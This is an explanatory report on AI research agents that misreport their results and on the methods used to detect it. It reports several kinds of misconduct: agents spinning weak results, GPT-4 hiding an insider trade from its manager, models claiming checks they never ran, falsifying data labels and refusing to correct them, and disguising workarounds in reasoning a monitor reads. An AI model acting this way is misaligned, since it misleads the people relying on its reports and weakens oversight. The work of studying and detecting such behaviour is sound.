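At the 5% level, the researchers can claim equivalence only if z₁ is above 1.645, which rules out a meaningful loss, and z₂ is below −1.645, which rules out a meaningful gain. In the example, s is about 1.48, so z₁ is 1.22 and z₂ is −0.14, and neither test passes. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −1 and 1, and here it runs from −1.6 to 3.2. With a difference of 0.1 and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.7, both tests would pass, and the agent could report that any effect is probably smaller than one point. The agent has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because a wide enough margin would make almost any null result look like equivalence.

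The experiment in the example had only about a 10% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, so it was unlikely to settle the question. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 17 times as many runs, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. An 80% chance of establishing equivalence would take about 19 times as many, even if the true difference were exactly zero. An agent may be able to do that many runs, but it should fix the number in advance, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant raises the chance of a false positive.

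### One set of results, written up twice

Suppose the method is a new way of training image classifiers. The agent planned to test it on three datasets but finished only one. The main measure was accuracy on all test images.

| Measure | New method minus baseline, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All test images (main measure) | +0.8 | −2.1 to 3.7 |
| Blurred images | +3.1 | 0.2 to 6.0 |
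| Rotated images | +0.4 | −2.5 to 3.3 |
| Dark images | −1.9 | −4.8 to 1.0 |

The agent could write either of the following abstracts, which run down the first two columns. Every number in the spun version is correct.

| Spun | Straight | What the spin changed |
|---|---|---|
| "We present a training method that makes image classifiers robust to blur." | "We tested whether a new training method improves overall accuracy." | The question now fits the best result. |
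| "We evaluate it on an established dataset." | "We planned to use three datasets but completed only one." | The reduced scope looks like the plan. |
| "It significantly improves accuracy on blurred images, by 3.1 points." | "On the main measure, the difference was 0.8 points (95% interval −2.1 to 3.7)." | A secondary measure replaces the main one. |
| "Overall accuracy also shows encouraging gains." | "This is inconclusive, since a gain or loss of one point would matter." | An inconclusive result becomes a partial success. |
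| (Nothing.) | "The gain on blurred images is not significant after correction for three secondary measures, and accuracy on dark images was 1.9 points lower (−4.8 to 1.0)." | The caveat and the unfavourable estimate are missing. |
| "The method works by teaching the network to ignore fine detail." | "We did not test why accuracy on blurred images might improve." | A guess about the mechanism becomes a finding. |

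## Telling deliberate spin from imitation and failure to notice

An agent might write "overall accuracy also shows encouraging gains", as in the spun abstract, for three different reasons. It may be spinning deliberately, which means it represents the result as weak but presents it as good to gain something, such as a higher score from an automated reviewer. It may be imitating what papers usually say at that point. Or it may have failed to notice that the result was weak. Representing a result as weak means that the information is present in the model and affects other things the agent does, such as which experiment it runs next or how it answers a direct question, whether or not the agent is conscious.

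The remedy for misreporting depends on its cause. A penalty may deter deliberate spin, but it can't help an agent that fails to detect that its result is weak. That agent needs better statistics, or a required check of the confidence interval before it writes. Different instructions or example papers might be enough to stop imitation. The wrong remedy can do harm. If developers train an agent that spins deliberately against an LLM judge that looks for overclaiming, the agent may learn to spin in ways the judge doesn't detect.

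The explanations can also occur together. If an agent fails to notice a problem at one stage and writes an optimistic report file, like those that Trehan and Chopra's agents relied on, an agent at the next stage could imitate that optimism. Training that rewards success could produce an agent that examines disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones. Such an agent would miss its errors because training had rewarded missing them, even though it never knew that a result was bad.

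### Changing one factor at a time

A single paper and its log can't show whether spin was deliberate, imitated or unnoticed. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that a single record of a run also can't show whether an agent derived its answer from the data it received. Any such record could have come from either of two agents that would respond differently if the data changed, so an evaluator that sees only that record has to score both the same. The argument also applies to spin, because one agent might have dropped an inflated claim if nobody had rewarded success, while another would have written it anyway. Researchers therefore need to rerun the agent with one factor changed.

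| Change | Deliberate spin | Imitation | Failure to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger reward for a positive result | More spin | Little change | Little change |
| A statement that null results are welcome | Less spin, if the agent believes it | Less spin, if it suggests a different kind of paper | Little change |
| A neutral question about the same data in a fresh context | Correct answer | Correct answer | Same mistake, unless the agent had overlooked the data |
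| A request to list all runs | Missing or relabelled runs, unless the agent expects a check | Complete list with the failures marked | Complete list with some failures marked as successes |
| A different genre, such as a bug report | Spin remains if it still pays | Spin mostly disappears | Same mistake |

The reward has to be part of the task, for example a line in the prompt about how reviewers will score the paper. Rewarding success during training would change the model itself and could increase deliberate spin, imitation and failure to notice.

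The neutral question identifies failures to notice but can't separate deliberate spin from imitation, because the model can read the data correctly in both cases. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent had noticed the problem when it wrote the paper, since the question supplies the data, which the agent may never have opened before. Researchers can check this by restoring the agent's context to the moment before the write-up and asking the question then.

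### A case with numbers

Suppose researchers want to know why the agent claimed its new recipe improved accuracy when the nine finished runs averaged slightly below the baseline. They start by giving deliberate spin a probability of 20%, and imitation and failure to notice 40% each. They then run three tests and estimate how likely each outcome would be under each explanation. All the percentages here are invented to show the method.

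| | Deliberate spin | Imitation | Failure to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that a fresh copy of the model reads the data correctly | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| *Probability after it does* | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| Chance that the agent's bug report admits there was no gain | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| *Probability after it does* | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| Chance that the claim disappears without a reward for success | 70% | 20% | 10% |
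| *Probability after it does* | 52% | 47% | 1% |

Each update multiplies the current probabilities by the chances in the next row, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. For example, after the fresh copy's answer, the products are 0.18, 0.36 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.66, gives 27%, 55% and 18%.

The first two tests nearly rule out a failure to notice and make imitation look likely. The reward test makes deliberate spin equally likely. If the claim had remained without the reward, the probability of imitation would have risen to 86% and that of deliberate spin would have fallen to 10%.

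This calculation assumes that the explanations are exclusive and that the tests are independent once the explanation is known. Neither assumption is quite true. The claim might also have disappeared by chance, because the same agent writes different papers on different attempts. Comparing rates is safer. If an agent spun 60% of its papers with the reward and 40% without it, researchers would need about 100 papers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A drop of that size would suggest that about a third of the spin depended on the reward.

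### Agents that build on false wins

An agent's own choices can show how it interpreted a result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 119 existing runs by matching what agents wrote with the experiments they ran. Two of its sources log the real result of each experiment: the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly, and Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design against a hidden grader. The team counted an experiment as a true improvement if it beat the best result so far in that run.

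| How the agent read the result | Truly improved (speedrun) | Truly improved (Chip-Bench) | Built on later (speedrun) | Built on later (Chip-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No stated verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, rerunning an unchanged configuration altered the loss by more than most configuration changes did, so the agents often mistook noise for progress. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on a false win. This is good evidence that the agents failed to notice the mistake, because an agent that knew a win was false would have had little to gain from spending its limited time on it.

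The argument doesn't work for Chip-Bench. Agents there built on supposed improvements slightly less often than on results they had interpreted as no improvement, so their choices are weak evidence of what they believed. The grader was also hidden, so they may not have been able to tell that a change hadn't helped.

The standard for a true improvement is strict. An agent may call a change an improvement because it beat the previous version, even though an earlier attempt did better. Only 16 runs log these results, so a few overconfident runs could greatly change the percentages. When an agent writes down little of its reasoning, Shi and colleagues can't tell whether it reasoned silently or not at all.

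### Chemistry agents that ignore their evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for cases where agents failed to use evidence in eight kinds of task, mostly from chemistry and materials science. In one, the agent must identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution. It can add reagents, run flame tests and watch for precipitates, but the sample is limited. A careful chemist would choose each test to distinguish between the remaining candidates and drop any that the result contradicted.

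The study covered more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. For a sample of the records, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and marked which steps used which others. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised one because the evidence had refuted it.

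Deliberate spin is a poor explanation for this, because the agents were trying to find the right answer and ignoring evidence could only hurt their scores. But the 68% is the share of records in which an agent ignored at least one result, so it could include an agent that used nine results and ignored one. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where some outputs may need no response, and was 60% in tasks that required hypotheses. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may use evidence better.

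Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better software around the model won't fix the problem. The choice between two agent frameworks accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. On the hardest tasks, giving agents the record of an earlier successful attempt helped only if the record was almost complete.

Neither framework made the agent state how each result changed its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that does, by tying every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. The hypotheses that the agent ended up supporting started with probabilities similar to those of the ones it refuted, and the two groups separated as evidence came in. This shows that the protocol gets an agent to record updates, though the updates could still be wrong.

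### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Agents sometimes notice a problem and still don't act on it. Zhang and Li gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about data from single cells, then edited the data files to remove or reverse the evidence for the correct answer. In one run where Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1, the agent noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

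With the evidence removed, runs with three Claude models stated only 35% of the time that the data couldn't decide the question, and 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. With the evidence reversed, 61% of runs gave the answer it now supported and 30% kept the old one. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, but their assessments of support still contained a warning. Only 13% of them claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversed evidence.

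Prior knowledge seems to be part of the cause. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless identifiers in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data but sometimes answered from what they had learned about the genes instead. This is close to imitation, since the answer repeats what one would expect from the literature. An agent writing a paper might likewise misreport a result more often when it contradicts a famous finding. Researchers could test this by giving invented names to the methods in an experiment.

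The agents also responded to being offered the option "the provided data are insufficient", which is similar to being told that null results are welcome. Adding this option more than halved the credit that Claude agents got for giving the original answer after the evidence was gone, and it didn't reduce accuracy on the intact data. The option contained no new information about the cells, so a simple inability to read the data can't explain all of the earlier answers, although the option may have prompted some agents to check again.

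Multiple-choice questions push agents towards an answer more strongly than most research does. But the pattern also appears in longer projects. Fei and colleagues' judge often found that agents had kept their conclusions despite identifying critical flaws in self-review.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

A benchmark that marks statements as true or false can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by comparing the model's statement under pressure (S), its belief (B) and the truth (T). They obtain B by asking about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with further indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. Accuracy depends on whether B matches T. A model lies if S contradicts B and it intends its audience to believe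 S.

In a research setting, one would compare what the data support, how the agent answers a neutral question about the data, and what it writes in the paper. If the agent fails to notice that a result is weak, its answer and the paper agree with each other, but both are wrong.

The full set of 1,500 examples covers six kinds of pressure. The one closest to research is "fabricated statistics", which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes as a test of whether a model invents or manipulates numerical data. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

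Newer models have higher honesty rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic used the original scoring, the comparable figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 73.4%.

MASK has two limits as a model for studying research reports. It counts only false statements, so an agent that left ten failed runs out of a paper could get a perfect score. It also doesn't test for intent. Ren and colleagues build a reason to mislead into each scenario, which makes a contradiction between the statement (S) and the belief (B) look like a lie. In an ordinary research task, imitation would produce the same contradiction, because the agent could answer the neutral question correctly and still write the usual upbeat sentence.

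Models can repeat what people tend to write. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Ren and colleagues note that the trend later reversed with still larger models.

### Misreported work in a 2026 system card

Models can misrepresent their own actions under pressure. In a 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 acted on an insider tip at a simulated trading firm and then hid this from its manager. More recent evidence comes from tests that developers run before releasing a model.

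OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In another test, the search tool didn't work, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this about ten times as often as Astra.

When an agent claims to have run a check it never ran, failure to notice is a less likely explanation than it is for a subtle statistical error, because the agent has the record of its own actions in its context. Imitation is still possible, since coding work usually ends with a message that the tests passed. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in its coding agents mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively.

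For the same system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested behaviour closer to scientific misconduct. In a simulated study of model welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up conversations, the model repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, and Astra falsified nothing in them. If the explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 cases of falsification occurring in the baseline runs, which were a third of the total, would be about one in 130 million. The falsification therefore depended on the agent's reasons for and against it, as you would expect if it was deliberate. A warning about harm could also make a careless agent more careful, but carelessness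 doesn't easily explain why the agent later refused to correct the labels.

Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### Reading intent from reasoning and activations

The most direct evidence of intent would be a line in the agent's stated reasoning such as "this result is bad, so I'll lead with another one". Such a line is strong evidence that the agent noticed the bad result, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it failed to notice. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes almost none, and more often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Astra could also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning.

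An agent's reasoning can also misstate why it did something. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. In impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment and is consistent with more motivated reasoning. A research agent that talked itself into a favourable reading in this way would fall between deliberate spin and failure to notice.

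The system card also reports a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour (which includes overclaiming success) in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor judged the models partly by their reasoning, so some of the difference may be due to Astra writing less that looks incriminating.

Intent is hard to judge from actions alone. An agent that drops an unfavourable run leaves the same trace whether it meant to mislead or thought the run was broken.

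Activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, might provide evidence beyond what the agent chose to write down. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to detect whether the model represents a result as weak. If the probe didn't detect this, the agent could have failed to notice the weakness, or the probe could be poor. If it did, that would count against a failure to notice, but the model could represent the result as weak in both deliberate spin and imitation.

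Changing an agent's activations is a stronger test than reading them. Ren and colleagues found that such interventions partly improved honesty on MASK. If one made an agent report its null result correctly, the agent probably already had the information. But the intervention might also have changed the agent's writing style, so imitation would still be a possible explanation.

A probe for intent would need to be trained on examples of deliberate spin. Instructed lies are easy to collect, but an agent that spins its results without instruction may have different internal activations. Researchers could instead collect papers from agents that read the data correctly when asked, and label each paper by whether the inflated claim disappeared when the reward for it was removed. Any mistakes in those labels would carry over to the probe.

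## Detecting spin from the text of a paper

Most readers can't rerun an agent or inspect its activations, but they can sometimes detect spin from the paper alone, by checking whether its conclusions match the reported results.

### How people code spin

The standard method comes from medicine. For *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues had two readers appraise each of 72 trial reports section by section, using a standard form. They found spin in 18% of titles, 38% of abstract results sections and 58% of abstract conclusions. In the main text, they found it in 29% of results sections and 50% of conclusions. According to *"Spin" in wound care research*, 49 of the 72 reports had spin somewhere in the abstract.

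Coders look for particular strategies. Authors may emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup that improved, or treat a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well. They may also make comparisons within each group and report that patients in both got better, which is no evidence that the new treatment helped. The machine learning equivalent is reporting that accuracy rose during training. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts with a non-significant main outcome, and the most common strategy in their results sections was the within-group comparison.

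Boutron and colleagues also graded the severity of spin. A conclusion has a high level of spin if, for example, it expresses no uncertainty, doesn't acknowledge the non-significant main outcome, or recommends the treatment anyway. In their review of 35 studies of spin, Chiu and colleagues found a high level of spin in 30% of abstracts from trials with non-significant results.

Across studies, the share of trial abstracts with spin ranged from 10% to 84%, although five studies of superiority trials with non-significant main outcomes found rates between 40% and 68%. Some of the variation comes from the coders. Chiu and colleagues found considerable differences in how researchers defined spin, and only 11 of the 23 teams that designed their own coding form had piloted it or tested its reliability. Most teams used at least two independent coders because they regarded the judgement as subjective.

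Coders agree more easily on the facts needed to judge spin than on whether a paper contains it. In a study of cancer trials by Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, two people independently decided whether each of 250 trials had met its main goal. They agreed on 243, and the seven disagreements came from simple mistakes. A program that checks such facts can therefore be tested against more reliable labels than one that decides whether wording is misleading.

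### A spin detector, step by step

*DeSpin* (Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) describes an early detector built on this principle. The tool extracts the facts a person would need, flags possible mismatches and leaves the user to decide whether the paper is spun. It uses simple rules for some of these tasks and small language models trained on hand-labelled sentences for the others.

The table gives an F1 score for each step. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the program finds). A perfect score is 100.

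| Step | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Find the results and conclusions in the abstract | 96.8 |
| Find the declared main outcome in the article | 88.4 |
| Find the outcomes that the abstract reports | 79.4 |
| Decide which reported outcome matches the declared one | 89.8 |
| Find p-values and phrases such as "significantly higher" | 97.9 |
| Link each outcome to its significance | 94.0 |

The program also looks up the trial's public registration and compares the main outcome recorded there with the article's. It then checks how prominently the abstract reports that outcome. In one example, the declared main outcome of a cancer trial was overall survival. The conclusion opened with a significant rise in complete tumour removals and mentioned the lack of a survival benefit only in a clause beginning with "although". The program matches "survival" with "overall survival", finds that it comes second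 and in a subordinate clause, and flags the sentence. If the abstract hadn't mentioned survival at all, the program would have flagged the omission.

The program also makes two simpler checks. It flags statements that treatments were similar if it finds no sign that the trial was designed to show similarity, and it flags comparisons within one group.

To clear an abstract that does report its main outcome, the program has to find the declared outcome, find the reported one and match them. The recall of these steps is 90%, 78% and 91%, so if their errors were independent, all three would succeed about 64% of the time. The program would wrongly flag many of the remaining abstracts. This is only a rough estimate, because recall for the first two steps is measured on words, not whole outcomes.

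The detector also depends on a declared outcome, which most machine learning papers lack. The spun abstract about image classifiers, for example, gave robustness to blur as its aim, so a detector that took the main outcome from that abstract would find no mismatch. The detector would need the original plan, which serves the same purpose as a trial registration. Koroleva and colleagues doubt that their algorithms would work outside medicine, since each field would first need its own study of what spin looks like.

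### Language models as detectors

Researchers have since used language models for parts of this work, with mixed results. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on the matching step alone. The best combination of three models, decided by vote, reached an F1 score of 78. Earlier models trained specifically for the task had scored 87 to 90, though on an easier dataset that included duplicates. Telling the models to reject outcomes that were only partly reported reduced the share of true matches that Llama 3 found from 58% to 33%. About one in ten of the models' explanations for their decisions contained hallucinations.

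Koechli and colleagues used a larger model, OpenAI's o1, to judge whether a trial had met its main goal, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and then from the full abstract. They treated the conclusions as suspect if the model judged the trial successful from the conclusions but unsuccessful from the full abstract.

This happened in 10 of the 104 failed trials. Six of the ten didn't mention the main outcome in their conclusions, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one didn't distinguish main from secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, in which the model had confused the new treatment with the comparison treatment. Since human coders usually find spin in about half or more of such abstracts, the test probably catches only the most misleading conclusions. It is also easy to adapt to machine learning papers. An editor could ask a model whether a new training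 method beat its baseline, first from the paper's conclusions and then from its results.

A third approach is to give a model a definition of spin and ask it whether an abstract fits. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) did this with GPT-4 Turbo. On 60 test abstracts, each scored four times, the model caught all the spun ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. It then flagged 296 of 663 abstracts (45%) from leading psychiatry journals. If its error rates were the same on these abstracts, the true share with spin would be about 39%.

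*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 22 models could detect spin in 60 abstracts. These were 30 originals from cancer trials and 30 versions that researchers had edited to remove the spin, often by stating outright that the treatment was not more effective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly, but the average across models was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. On 150 abstracts from other medical fields, paired with clean versions written by GPT-4o, the average fell to 60% and the best model reached 77%.

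### Checking claims against evidence

Spin detectors look for known patterns, but a claim can lack support in many other ways. SciFact, a 2020 dataset, tests the more general task of checking scientific claims against published research. A system receives a short claim and must find research abstracts that support or refute it and mark the sentences that serve as evidence.

Checking a whole paper is harder, because a claim in the introduction may depend on a table ten pages later. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, in which models read full papers, identify the claims and connect each one with its evidence. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, which uses real errors that the papers' authors have acknowledged or that led to a retraction. These errors are well established, but the set is incomplete, so if a model finds a real mistake that nobody had noticed,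 the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. The SPOT team therefore recommends that experts check what the models flag.

False alarms are a serious problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open models the full texts of articles from eight journals and asked about "clear errors". All three models reported such errors in most articles, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the journals. Some of those articles surely contain errors. But if one article in ten had a serious error and a model flagged 90% of all articles, including every faulty one, eight out of nine alarms would still be false.

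Making a prompt stricter or more lenient doesn't necessarily help. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge the methods in 1,099 research proposals. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, but left out the results. *SoundnessBench* compared the models' judgments with reviewers' soundness scores for the full papers.

| Prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals accepted |
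|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 91.8% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 80.1% | 36.2% |

If a model guessed, the percentage of weak proposals it rejected and the percentage of sound ones it accepted would add up to 100. Here they add up to 118 with the standard prompt and 116 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling weak proposals from sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 125 to 139. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reviewers had seen results that the models hadn't. But even on 327 proposals that experts judged from the same text as the models, the models accepted 65% of the weak ones with the standard prompt.

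### Arithmetic that can't be right

Some checks need no judgement. The program statcheck, for example, reads statistical tests from a paper and recalculates their p-values. A t-test of the nine finished runs of the new image recipe against the baseline gives t = −1.048 with eight degrees of freedom, which implies p = 0.325. If the agent had written p = 0.032, statcheck would flag the mismatch. This only works if the paper reports the test in full, and many agents don't report one. None of the seven manuscripts that Beel and colleagues examined contained a p-value.

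The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, works on averages of whole numbers. Suppose the twelve-run paper reports an accuracy of 82.4% on a test set of 150 images. The number of correct answers must be whole, but 82.4% of 150 is 123.6. With 123 correct answers the accuracy would be 82.0%, and with 124 it would be 82.7%. No model can score 82.4% on this test set in a single run, so the reported figure is wrong.

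GRIM becomes less effective as the number of images grows. With 150 images, only 151 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so an invented one has about a 15% chance of passing. With 1,000 images, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so GRIM can't catch anything. Averaging over several runs has the same effect, because nine runs on 150 images give 1,350 answers. GRIM can also raise a false alarm if the agent dropped some images without reporting it, though a reader would want to know about the missing images too. Neither test can catch a number that was correctly calculated from the wrong run.

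### Models that fall for spin

A model that can recognise spin may still be misled by it. Yun and colleagues asked their 22 models to detect spin and also to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment in each abstract was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the spun version 3.38 points higher than the clean one. Human experts who rated the same abstracts in an earlier study gave the spun version 0.71 points more. Every model was more susceptible than the experts, including those that were good at detecting spin. The models also tended to rate a trial as more rigorous when its abstract was spun, while the experts rated it as less rigorous.

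The difference shows how much wording affects the models' ratings, but it doesn't show which rating is right. The clean versions sometimes contained facts missing from the originals, such as death rates, so not all of the gap comes from tone. Still, the experts' ratings differed much less between the same versions.

Spin in the abstracts carried over into the models' summaries. The 22 models rewrote the abstracts for a reader aged about ten, and three of them then rated the treatment based on the summaries. They scored it 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. No people rated the summaries, and the three raters had themselves proved susceptible to spin.

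Prompting a model to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment cut the gap from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Giving the model the correct label cut it only to 1.94, so making the judgment seems to help more than being given the answer. On the wider set of abstracts, the gap started smaller, at 1.99, and the correct label helped more than the extra step.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but a test of current ones found a similar gap between what a model can judge and what it writes. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models tested made the questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had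 established, though they recognised most of these overstatements when asked separately to check the full texts.

Greater capability didn't solve the problem. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made better judgements, but their answers differed more from those judgements. A fixed procedure worked much better. When Zyskind assembled the answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of each cited paper, Astra reported the open questions clearly 95% of the time. These results concern literature summaries, so they don't show whether a spun abstract would still make current models rate a treatment more highly. They do suggest that a reviewing system should check claims one at a time before forming an overall opinion.

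Models that read only abstracts are at a further disadvantage. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Except in the social sciences and humanities, the discussion section usually made weaker claims than the abstract or the conclusions.

Authors can exploit this susceptibility. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of more than 500 preprints, in which changing the presentation but not the methods or results raised the scores from AI reviewers. An agent that revises its paper until an LLM judge approves could therefore learn to add spin without being asked.

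### Runs the paper never mentions

Selective reporting can sometimes be detected across a large set of papers even when it isn't visible in any single one. If an agent reports every test it runs, about a fifth of its significant p-values should fall between 0.04 and 0.05 if none of its methods work, and fewer if some do. An agent whose significant p-values mostly fall in that range has probably been searching for significance.

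A single paper shows no such pattern. Suppose the twelve-run agent writes that it trained a classifier with the new recipe, scored 80.9% on 1,000 test images and beat the baseline of 80.0%. The numbers pass GRIM, the conclusion matches the reported result, and the wording is restrained. Another agent might have run the recipe only once, scored 80.9% and written exactly the same paper. A method that reads only the text cannot tell the two papers apart, however capable its model. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for misconduct using only the papers, it did little better than chance. The number of runs has to come from the agent's records.

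## Checking a paper's claims against logs and code

The agent that ran the recipe once would leave different records from the agent that ran it twelve times. The trace log lists every run in order, including the abandoned ones. The result files contain the numbers the experiments produced, and the code shows what the agent tested.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) lists typical checks, such as whether every function named in a report exists in the source code, whether the stated settings match the program and whether the reported values match the raw results. Each check starts with a statement in the paper and compares it with the records. These checks can expose a fabricated or misattributed number, but they miss selective reporting because the paper contains no statement about an omitted run. To find omissions, an auditor has to list the runs in the records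 and see which ones the paper leaves out.

Auditors can also rerun the code. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for 75 papers from their own AI scientist system, also called ScientistOne, and four others. They compared each reported score with the score from the new run, and had language models judge whether the method section described the code. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch. Across the other four systems, 20% to 80% of papers passed the method check, and for the worst system only 42% passed the score check. ScientistOne, which links each claim to its source while it drafts the paper, passed 12 of 12 score checks and 14 of 15 method checks. The same team designed the system and the audit around one standard, so a good result was likely. Rerunning can't reveal post-hoc selection, because the best of the twelve runs should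 score about 80.9% again if an auditor repeats it with its original seed.

### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting faults in AI-generated research. For each of four faults, they built a set of 200 projects from work by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was too rare, they inserted it. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for the fault, once with the paper alone and once with the paper, logs and code.

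| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

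Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The logs and code helped most with detecting data leakage, which an auditor can often see in a few lines of code. Post-hoc selection was the hardest fault to catch, probably because the auditor has to compare the paper with the whole history of the project.

The improvement is convincing, though less certain than the paper claims. Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four faults. But for post-hoc selection, correct verdicts rose from 107 to 140 out of 200, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

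The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the team had made sure that the inserted faults showed up in the logs. It may also have been harder, because the published prompt for post-hoc selection ends by asking whether the paper being judged involves data leakage, apparently a copying error. If the judge received that question, the 67% figure may understate its ability. Newer models would probably also do better.

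### How many of the flags would be right?

In a real collection of papers, the share with a given fault is unlikely to be exactly half. Let π be that share, t the share of faulty papers that the auditor catches and f the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags. Then

Pr(fault, given a flag) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers involve post-hoc selection. An auditor that catches 67% of them flags 134. With a false-alarm rate of 27%, it also flags 216 of the other 800. Only 134 of its 350 flags, about 38%, are correct.

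| Papers with post-hoc selection | Flags that are right | Unflagged papers that still have the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 38% | 10% |
| 50% | 71% | 31% |

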